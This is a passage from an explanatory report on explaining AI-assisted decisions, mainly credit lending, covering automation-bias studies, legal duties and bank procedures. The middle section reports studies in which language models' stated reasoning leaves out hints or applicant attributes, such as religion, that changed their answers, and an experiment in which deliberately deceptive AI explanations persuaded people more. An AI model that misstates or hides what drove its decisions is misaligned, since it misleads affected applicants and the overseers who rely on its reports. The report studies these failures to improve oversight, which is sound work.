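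*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of the field, describes another study in which heatmaps added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, though the last gain was not statistically significant. But the surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so they may already have settled on an answer.

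Doctors may find an explanation harder to dismiss if it looks like evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes but also abandoned 23 right answers.

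When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise how supportive the sources looked, so the second group of questions may have been harder. But the loan officer faces a similar difficulty with the stranger's missed payment.

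### Where expertise protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience reduced overreliance. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
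|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups did about equally well. A bank that judged its officers only on ordinary files could therefore miss large differences in how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

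Two other studies found that trainees were more vulnerable. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), which included heatmaps, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that radiology residents with more advanced training had about one-eleventh the odds of error from automation bias that their less advanced colleagues had (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

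Professionals who have been trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all of them had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

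The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. But a bank can't assume that officers who have taken a similar course will catch wrong scores. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), found that 72 physicians trained in AI did better when the screen showed cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be.

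Members of one profession can also react differently to the same system. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied ten sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The sonographers varied in how much they trusted the explainable model, how much they relied on it and how well they performed. Similarly, a bank that looks only at its team's average could miss one officer who follows every score.

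### Improving on bad advice

Experts sometimes turn poor advice into a good decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

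| Advice | Optimal treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different dose. But they also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than physicians without AI did, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. None of the three groups with AI did significantly better or worse than physicians without it.

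Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who received less directive advice in the form of options to avoid. Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated when these pointed in opposite directions. Both findings are reasons to doubt that replacing a recommendation with more options always helps.

A loan officer who can only approve or refuse has fewer ways to improve on bad advice. If the officer could also offer a smaller loan or ask for another document, they could respond to a doubtful score without rejecting it entirely.

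### Advice that fits what officials already believe

Experts are less likely to catch a wrong AI output when it matches what they expect. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers scenarios in which they had to intercept fleeing suspects. In one scenario, robbers had attacked a cash machine, and the AI recommended waiting either near the highway, where officers expected the robbers to go, or somewhere officers did not expect them to go. Some officers also saw a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by highway.

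Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their own judgement, while the explanation made no significant difference. Those who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. The scenarios had no known right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how often officers accepted wrong advice. But Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct an AI's errors if they share its bias. The loan officer could overlook the stranger's missed payment for a similar reason.

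Selten and colleagues connect their result to work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But with either source, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. They did not find this in a third experiment, with civil servants, and suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more aware of discrimination.

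Selective adherence is hard to detect from averages. A reviewer might catch most of a system's mistakes but miss mainly those that harm one group.

In a study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers trusted the AI more when they saw text and visual explanations together, but they did not make better decisions.

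Officers can also reject advice that would have corrected their own bias. In a study co-written with a member of Colombia's National Police, González, De Martini and colleagues examined predictions based on crime data that over-represented some groups. Officers who missed this overestimated crime in those groups. An algorithm adjusted for the over-representation, but the officers overrode its adjustments, so the predictions did not improve.

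### Recruiters and bankers who see the discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment much closer to the loan case, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back in a game with real money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

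About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had. The screen also explained each recommendation by showing how every characteristic counted. Users of the generic AI could see "Male" marked with two pluses and "Female" with two minuses.

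The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally. Those who worked without AI favoured women and Germans. Those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. All participants with AI saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped or harmed. But participants did not discount the advice even when a discriminatory factor was visible in the explanation.

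However, even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system, but the AI had learned from these same applicants, while a bank's system has to assess new ones. People can therefore underuse a system's useful information and still absorb some of its bias.

### What interviews add

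The experiment showed that professionals followed the discriminatory AI but not why they did. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore invited 13 of them to interviews and small workshops, where the participants thought aloud while repeating parts of the task. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had been right.

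Interviews can reveal pressures at work that an experiment leaves out, but people's accounts of their own work may be wrong. The interviewees thought they were better than the AI at judging individual cases, although most participants in the experiment would have earned more by following it. People who volunteer for interviews may also differ from colleagues who decline.

For the field study *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, interviewed people involved in credit decisions in Germany. They found that the idea of one person supervising one system did not match how banks work. Several people handle an application at different stages, and none sees the whole process.

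Typically, a credit agency supplies a score, which the bank feeds into its own model. The result appears as a traffic light. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow means a risk analyst reviews the file and makes the final decision. Front-desk employees meet the customer, enter the data and can see the scores, but have no authority to decide clear cases.

Advisers can still affect the outcome by referring a case for manual processing. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he thought could not get a mortgage, until a colleague told him, "Just process it manually." The model could not take into account that their low income was temporary.

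At such a bank, what happens to the loan applicant would depend on the colour of her score. If 608 is yellow, an analyst examines her file and might question the missed payment. If it is red, the bank refuses her without an analyst's review, unless a front-desk employee notices a problem and persuades somebody to look. A better explanation on the analyst's screen would not help her if the analyst never saw her file.

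Some employees did not know whether their bank used AI or fixed rules, or what the system's limits were. HIIG warns that this could lead them either to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. Most of the systems were rule-based, so the study is stronger evidence about how banks divide up the work than about how employees respond to AI. Interviews also can't measure how many wrong scores employees catch.

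### Watching people work

Observers can notice things that employees miss or forget to mention. A researcher who sits beside the loan officer for a week could record which documents he opens, when he phones an applicant and whom he asks for advice. She might find that the payment record is in a separate program that takes two minutes to load, and that officers skip it when the queue is long.

People may work more carefully when an observer is watching. One physician in the sepsis experiment said of the AI, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." An observer also sees only a few officers and files, and may not know which scores are wrong. Observation is therefore better for finding out how mistakes could go unnoticed than for counting them.

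### What override logs can and can't show

Banks can cheaply record every score, every decision and the time between them. Such logs cover all the officers and do not depend on anyone's memory. The obvious statistic is the override rate, the share of scores that officers reject, but the same rate can describe very different situations. Here are two invented banks that each process 1,000 files:

| | Good system, attentive officers | Poor system, inattentive officers |
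|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong scores overridden | 20 | 10 |
| Right scores overridden | 0 | 10 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |

Officers at the first bank catch every mistake, while those at the second miss 90. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean the system is poor or officers distrust a good one. To interpret the rate, a bank needs to know which scores were wrong, for example by having someone independently check a sample of files.

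Comparisons within the logs can be more informative than the overall override rate. If one officer overrides 10% of scores and a colleague with similar files overrides none, the bank has a reason to look at both. If officers override low scores more often for men than for women with similar applications, this could indicate selective adherence.

Logs can also record why people changed their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents recorded why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, their reasons were fairly evenly split between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more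 than themselves. The AI may have reassured them without making them look at the image again.

Recorded reasons are still self-reports. A busy officer may pick the first item on a menu of reasons, or write whatever he expects his manager to accept.

### Workshops that join different professions

Gaudeul and colleagues also held a workshop with 14 researchers from several disciplines and another with eight policymakers from the Commission. The participants discussed the results and proposed remedies, including reviewing override decisions and focusing more on real outcomes than on compliance with rules.

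In the loan case, a lawyer might want the screen to list every factor the applicant is entitled to know. A psychologist could object that the loan officer will stop reading after the third factor. An engineer could say whether the system can show the officer and the applicant different screens.

Researchers record the proposals, the disagreements and the reasons for both. A workshop can show that a remedy is legally acceptable and technically possible, but agreement among experts is not evidence that it works. Senior or confident participants may also dominate the discussion, so the workshop should include people who review files every day.

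### Workload, blame and loss of skill

Researchers often suspect that working conditions cause overreliance, but the experiments above mostly varied the advice or the explanation rather than the conditions. A trial registration on MedPath, a clinical trials website, lists time pressure, financial incentives for speed and fatigue on long shifts as possible causes of automation bias among doctors. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also reports concern about overreliance under time pressure and heavy workloads. These effects are plausible, but they are assumed rather than measured.

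A bank could look for the effect of workload by comparing override rates in its logs on busy and quiet days. If officers override a smaller share of scores on busy days, they may be checking less. Busy days may also bring different kinds of applicants, so the bank should compare similar files.

Fear of blame can make loan officers follow a low score even if they doubt it. If an officer overrides the score and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loss to him, but if he follows a wrong score and refuses a good applicant, nobody sees a loss. A bank that investigates only bad loans therefore encourages its officers to accept wrong refusals.

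A professional's rank also matters. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) found that 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI errors that sound confident. One consultant surgeon feared that "a junior doctor may not feel able to question" such an answer. A new loan officer may feel equally unable to question a score from a system their managers paid for.

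If officers always see the score first, experienced ones may over time get out of practice at judging files, and new ones may never learn how. The mammogram experiment suggests why this matters, since the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. A bank could let officers assess some files before they see the score, which would keep them in practice and show whether their own judgement is getting worse.

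## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A loan officer may struggle to read a table of SHAP values, and most applicants would. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can turn them into a fluent paragraph. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, cite research in which readers preferred such text to raw tables of attributions.

Software computes SHAP values from the scoring system's own outputs, whereas a language model generates reasons the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe how the output arose.

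*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that influenced the decision and correctly describes how. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful because it omits one of these factors or cites something that had no influence.

Many readers don't expect either failure. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine of them took at least some of its explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Such explanations usually argue that an answer is right rather than describe why the model produced it.

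### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, the reasoning acknowledged hints that had influenced the answer only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

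Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

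DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its result in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that he counted acknowledgements more generously. Another way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the test, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often a model would omit something from a refusal letter.

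A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A bank that showed applicants only the final answer could hide the reasoning, which is the part most likely to reveal what influenced the model.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on a task close to the loan case. The models approved or rejected 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each attribute under test, software created two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that attribute. The researchers looked for attributes that significantly shifted approvals, but that the reasoning cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. These are some of the largest effects:

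| Attribute of the application | Model | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant from an ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 points |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 points |
| Applicant from a religious minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 points |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 points |

In one pair, the applications differed only in one sentence about religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion. The explanation for the rejection treated the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable problem, while the one for the approval treated the same debt as outweighed by good credit. Someone who received only the rejection would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

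The effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other features of the synthetic applications may partly explain the direction of the effects. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant.

Newer models still have this problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. Some factors that substantially changed the decisions were missing from the explanations. Conversely, when the researchers raised a probability in the scenario, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A refusal letter could likewise list a factor that did not affect the decision.

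Lenders often refuse people because something is missing from their application. Rastogi (2026) tested this kind of reason in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using questions about films and people. Small open models chose between candidate answers, each with a short profile, and named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added that fact and asked again.

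With three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant with three other models, or with the first three when they had more candidates to choose from. About 32% of the specific reasons were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing information. This is like a bank refusing an applicant for not providing proof of income that she had attached.

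Rerunning a model with a changed input gives better evidence of why it gave an answer than reading its stated reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to do this for thousands of unexpected behaviours. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the agents renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names had caused the errors, although they made no difference to what the code did.

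The agents also wrote an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues consider many of these explanations compelling but probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they treat only the measured results as reliable. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict which changes to the input would matter.

### Rewording computed reasons

A bank can compute the reasons for an output separately and have a language model put them into words, instead of asking the model why the output arose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) favours this approach, concluding that language models are suited to presenting auditable feature attributions but should not replace the methods that compute them.

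The wording of an explanation can still be wrong. Pratama and Tseng built a system that predicts loan defaults, combined SHAP and LIME values, and passed the most important factors to a small language model. They then checked the explanation it wrote for one applicant, who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business. The system put the applicant's risk of default at 94%.

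| Factor | Effect on the predicted risk | What the text claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | Raised it most | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Purpose of the loan | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it slightly | Raised it |

The prompt stated whether each of the top factors raised or lowered the risk, but the explanation gave the wrong direction for two of them and added age, which was not on the list. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on common assumptions about credit, such as that lending for ventures is risky. This is a single case with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

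They propose three automatic checks. The text must name only factors from the list, get their direction right, and include the most important one. If it fails any check, the bank should send a letter from a fixed template instead. These checks would have stopped the faulty text.

However, they would not catch every invented detail. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) had several language models restate the logged decisions of a fault detector for industrial equipment. Of 1,300 texts, 1,296 followed the rules in the prompt. But the author read a sample of 50 and found that some went beyond the evidence. Seven named a specific kind of data corruption when the log left three possibilities open. A refusal letter could similarly turn "missed payment" into "missed credit card payment", even though the log doesn't identify the type of debt.

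### How written reasons affect readers

Kim and colleagues followed their observations with an experiment on 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes/no questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants gave the same answer as Theta at these rates:

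| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Averaged over answers with and without sources, acceptance rose from about 70% to 79% when Theta was right and from about 73% to 80% when it was wrong. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

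With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a bank would want. Adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers. This suggests that a loan officer might do better with just a link to the payment record than with the link and a persuasive paragraph.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, whereas a language model's sources sometimes aren't.

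Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when Theta's explanations contradicted themselves: 69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. A language model that writes more consistently could remove this warning sign without giving more accurate answers.

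People open evidence more often when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

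| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance, so the study found no clear sign that explanations increased overreliance. But people who saw explanations opened less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues think access to evidence made people more critical. That is plausible and fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can verify the answer. The experiment can't confirm it, though, because every group had the evidence. Participants could also choose more research without penalty, whereas a loan officer with a queue of files may not have that option.

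(The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its correlation between trust in the AI and following its advice comes from the same 208 people.)

Explanations can do more harm when someone intends them to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

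Wrong AI verdicts on news headlines, given without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more when a misleading explanation supported it. Explanations were less persuasive when their claims would not have proved the headline even if true.

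Danry and colleagues produced these explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". Kim and colleagues got theirs by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. A bank would be using nearly the same method if it gave a language model an application marked "refused" and asked for the reasons. The model would probably produce convincing reasons whether or not the refusal was right.

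### Can generated reasons state the procedure actually applied?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data. The case did not concern text from a language model, so how the standard applies to such text is not settled law. The standard concerns what an explanation contains, which suggests that a bank may use a language model to draft one, as long as each statement is true of the decision being explained and the bank can show that it is.

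Suppose the bank's log contains the applicant's score, the threshold, the points for each factor and the officer's note that he followed the score. A language model only turns these entries into a letter. The letter could qualify, because the bank can trace every statement in it to a log entry. It would not qualify if the log were wrong about how the system worked or if the letter left out a main factor.

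If the language model receives only the application and the outcome, it might write, "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." The applicant would probably believe this, but the scoring rule never compares income with the size of the loan. The rationale is invented, so the letter could not qualify. It would also seem to break the US rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the model happened to name the missed payment, the letter might be accurate, but the bank could check this only by consulting the log.

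The same problem arises with the officer's own reasons, which Article 86 of the AI Act may require the bank to explain. If he never recorded why he refused her, a language model has no reasons to restate. If he signed a plausible draft the next day, his signature would not show that the draft gave his actual reasons.

The hardest case is when the language model itself assesses the application. Its stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced it, as the loan experiment shows. The bank could instead record the data and instructions the model received, then rerun it with and without the missed payment. If the model recommended refusal in 28 of 30 runs with the missed payment and 3 of 30 without it, the bank would have good evidence that the missed payment affected the recommendation.

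Such a test could provide the counterfactual information that the Court suggested might be enough. But it would not detect influences the bank did not think to vary, such as the tone of the application. A court might also doubt that a list of such results describes the "principles" the system applied.

Even a language model that only rewords logged facts can make a letter less useful by leaving out details. "Recent payment difficulties" may fairly summarise the applicant's record, but it gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. If the letter named the lender and the date of the missed payment, she could see that she had never borrowed from that lender.

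## How does an organisation turn the duties into routine practice?

The bank can name the lender and the date of the missed payment in its refusal letter only if its system stores both. Somebody therefore has to plan the letter before the bank buys the system. According to the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection authority, everyone involved in a decision contributes to explaining it, from the manager who sets the requirements for the system to the employee who uses its output. Senior management is responsible overall. The bank could divide the work like this:

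| Task | Who is responsible | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| List the decisions and the duties they trigger | Compliance team | Register of decisions |
| Secure the supplier's information | Product manager, with the purchasing team | Contract |
| Write down what each audience wants to know | Product manager | List of questions |
| Choose an explanation method | Data science team | Note on the method and its limits |
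| Log each decision | IT team and loan officer | Decision log |
| Draft the letter and try it out | Customer communications team | Template and test results |
| Answer requests | One named employee, with a deputy | Register of requests |
| Protect trade secrets | Legal team | List of what the bank can disclose, and to whom |
| Update everything when the system changes | Product manager | Change log |

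### What to settle before buying

The compliance team should list decisions rather than systems, because one scoring system can lead to several decisions with different legal consequences:

| What happens | What the bank may owe |
|---|---|
| The system refuses an application automatically | An explanation under the GDPR and the credit rules, and human review on request |
| An officer refuses an application after seeing the score | An explanation under the credit rules, under Article 86 of the AI Act once it applies, and under the GDPR if the score effectively decides |
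| The bank approves an application | An explanation under the credit rules if the applicant asks |
| Officers work with the scores | Training, authority and support for the officers |

The list should also include steps that settle the outcome before anyone formally decides, such as a red light that stops a file from reaching an analyst. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, counts calculating a credit score as such a preliminary decision. Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned the manual. If a credit agency calculates the score with its own AI system, the agency is probably the deployer who has to explain it. A bank that uses credit scores should therefore record where each one comes from.

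In the loan case, the bank runs the system itself but the supplier knows how it works. The ICO holds the buyer primarily responsible for being able to explain decisions, even if another company built everything. If an off-the-shelf product can't provide reasons, the buyer may need separate software to compute them. It is easier to get this information from the supplier before signing, so the contract should cover:

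- the contribution of each input to each score, in a format the bank can store;
- the source of each input, with access to the original payment record;
- the comparison group and other settings behind the explanations;
- a version number for the model, and notice before each update;
- help within a fixed time, such as ten days, when an applicant or authority asks for more;
- training for the loan officers.

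A standard data protection clause would not cover most of this. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized companies, lists minimum terms for contracts with outside AI services: the parties' roles, whether the supplier may train on the customer's data, how long it keeps the data, and who else receives them. A bank could agree all of these terms and still have no right to learn why an applicant scored 608. The ICO is planning guidance on buying AI tools, but it will focus on data protection, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

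The bank can also test the supplier's promises. It could give the supplier 20 old applications, some with known errors in the payment record, and ask for the explanations that an officer and an applicant would receive. If the explanations wouldn't help anyone find the errors, the bank can ask for changes or choose another product.

The bank and the supplier should cover trade secrets in the same negotiation. They could agree that the letter will name the data and the main reasons, while the exact formula stays confidential. The contract must still let the bank give the formula to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much information the applicant receives.

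### Which guidance helps with the content?

The officer, the applicant and the auditor need different information, and the product manager can write down their questions before anyone chooses software. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation that can help to organise these questions. The Austrian manual includes a model letter for answering requests under Article 86, which covers some of the same ground:

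| ICO type | What the loan applicant could learn | Austrian model letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The missed payment counted most against her | Included |
| Responsibility | Which team reviewed the score and how to ask for a new review | Includes who reviewed the output, as a recommendation |
| Data | Which facts the system used and where they came from | Includes the facts, but has no field for their sources |
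| Fairness | How the bank checks whether the system treats groups equally | No separate field |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the scores are | No separate field |
| Impact | How the bank monitors the system's effects on people | Covers the effects of this decision on her |

The ICO also separates information about the process from information about the outcome. "We test our system for bias every year" describes the process, while "your missed payment lowered your score" explains the outcome. Reassurance about the process is easier to write because the same text fits every applicant, but it gives them nothing to check.

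Organisations don't have to give every type of explanation to every person. The ICO's draft guidance, *Explaining AI decisions part 2*, suggested prioritising rationale and responsibility explanations in most cases. For the loan applicant, the data explanation is at least as important. She needs to see which payment record the bank used, because the mistake is in that record, not in the reasoning.

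The model letter goes further than the ICO's explanation types in describing how the human and the system worked together. In it, the bank states whether the system's influence was high, medium or low. According to the manual, the bank should also report whether a human could have corrected the output, and whether anyone did. These details fit Article 86, which concerns the whole decision.

Neither guide is binding. The Austrian recommendations date from early 2025, before any court had interpreted Article 86, and their timetable predates the 2026 amendments. The ICO wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance describes good practice under UK law and carries a notice that it is under review because that law changed in 2025. New guidance on automated decisions is due in winter 2026, according to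 the ICO's *Technology* page, and in mid-November the ICO still described it as forthcoming.

The ICO also intends to write a statutory code that covers explainability. As of March 2026, the government was still preparing the legislation that will require the code, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update March 2026* (2026). An EU bank can use the ICO's six types of explanation as a checklist, but following them doesn't show that the bank complies with EU law.

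International standards help more with organising the work than with writing the explanations. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, including who is responsible for what, but it doesn't specify what a bank should write in a refusal letter. The draft European standards on transparency and human oversight mainly address providers.

### Can a score identify the right explanation method?

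Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) propose a more systematic way to choose an explanation method in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert among them worked out which properties different articles of the AI Act require. Mandatory properties get a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

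They count five of the properties for Article 86. DiCE, in the last column, is software that generates counterfactuals, and Anchors explains an output with a short if-then rule.

| Property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that influenced the output | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaves out no factor that did | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays stable for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
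| Resists manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Is brief | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Score for Article 86** | | **0.80** | **0.68** | **0.67** |

The formula divides the ratings by 5 and takes weighted averages within three groups: faithfulness (the first two rows), robustness (the next two) and brevity. It then averages the three groups. SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, which gives 0.80 overall.

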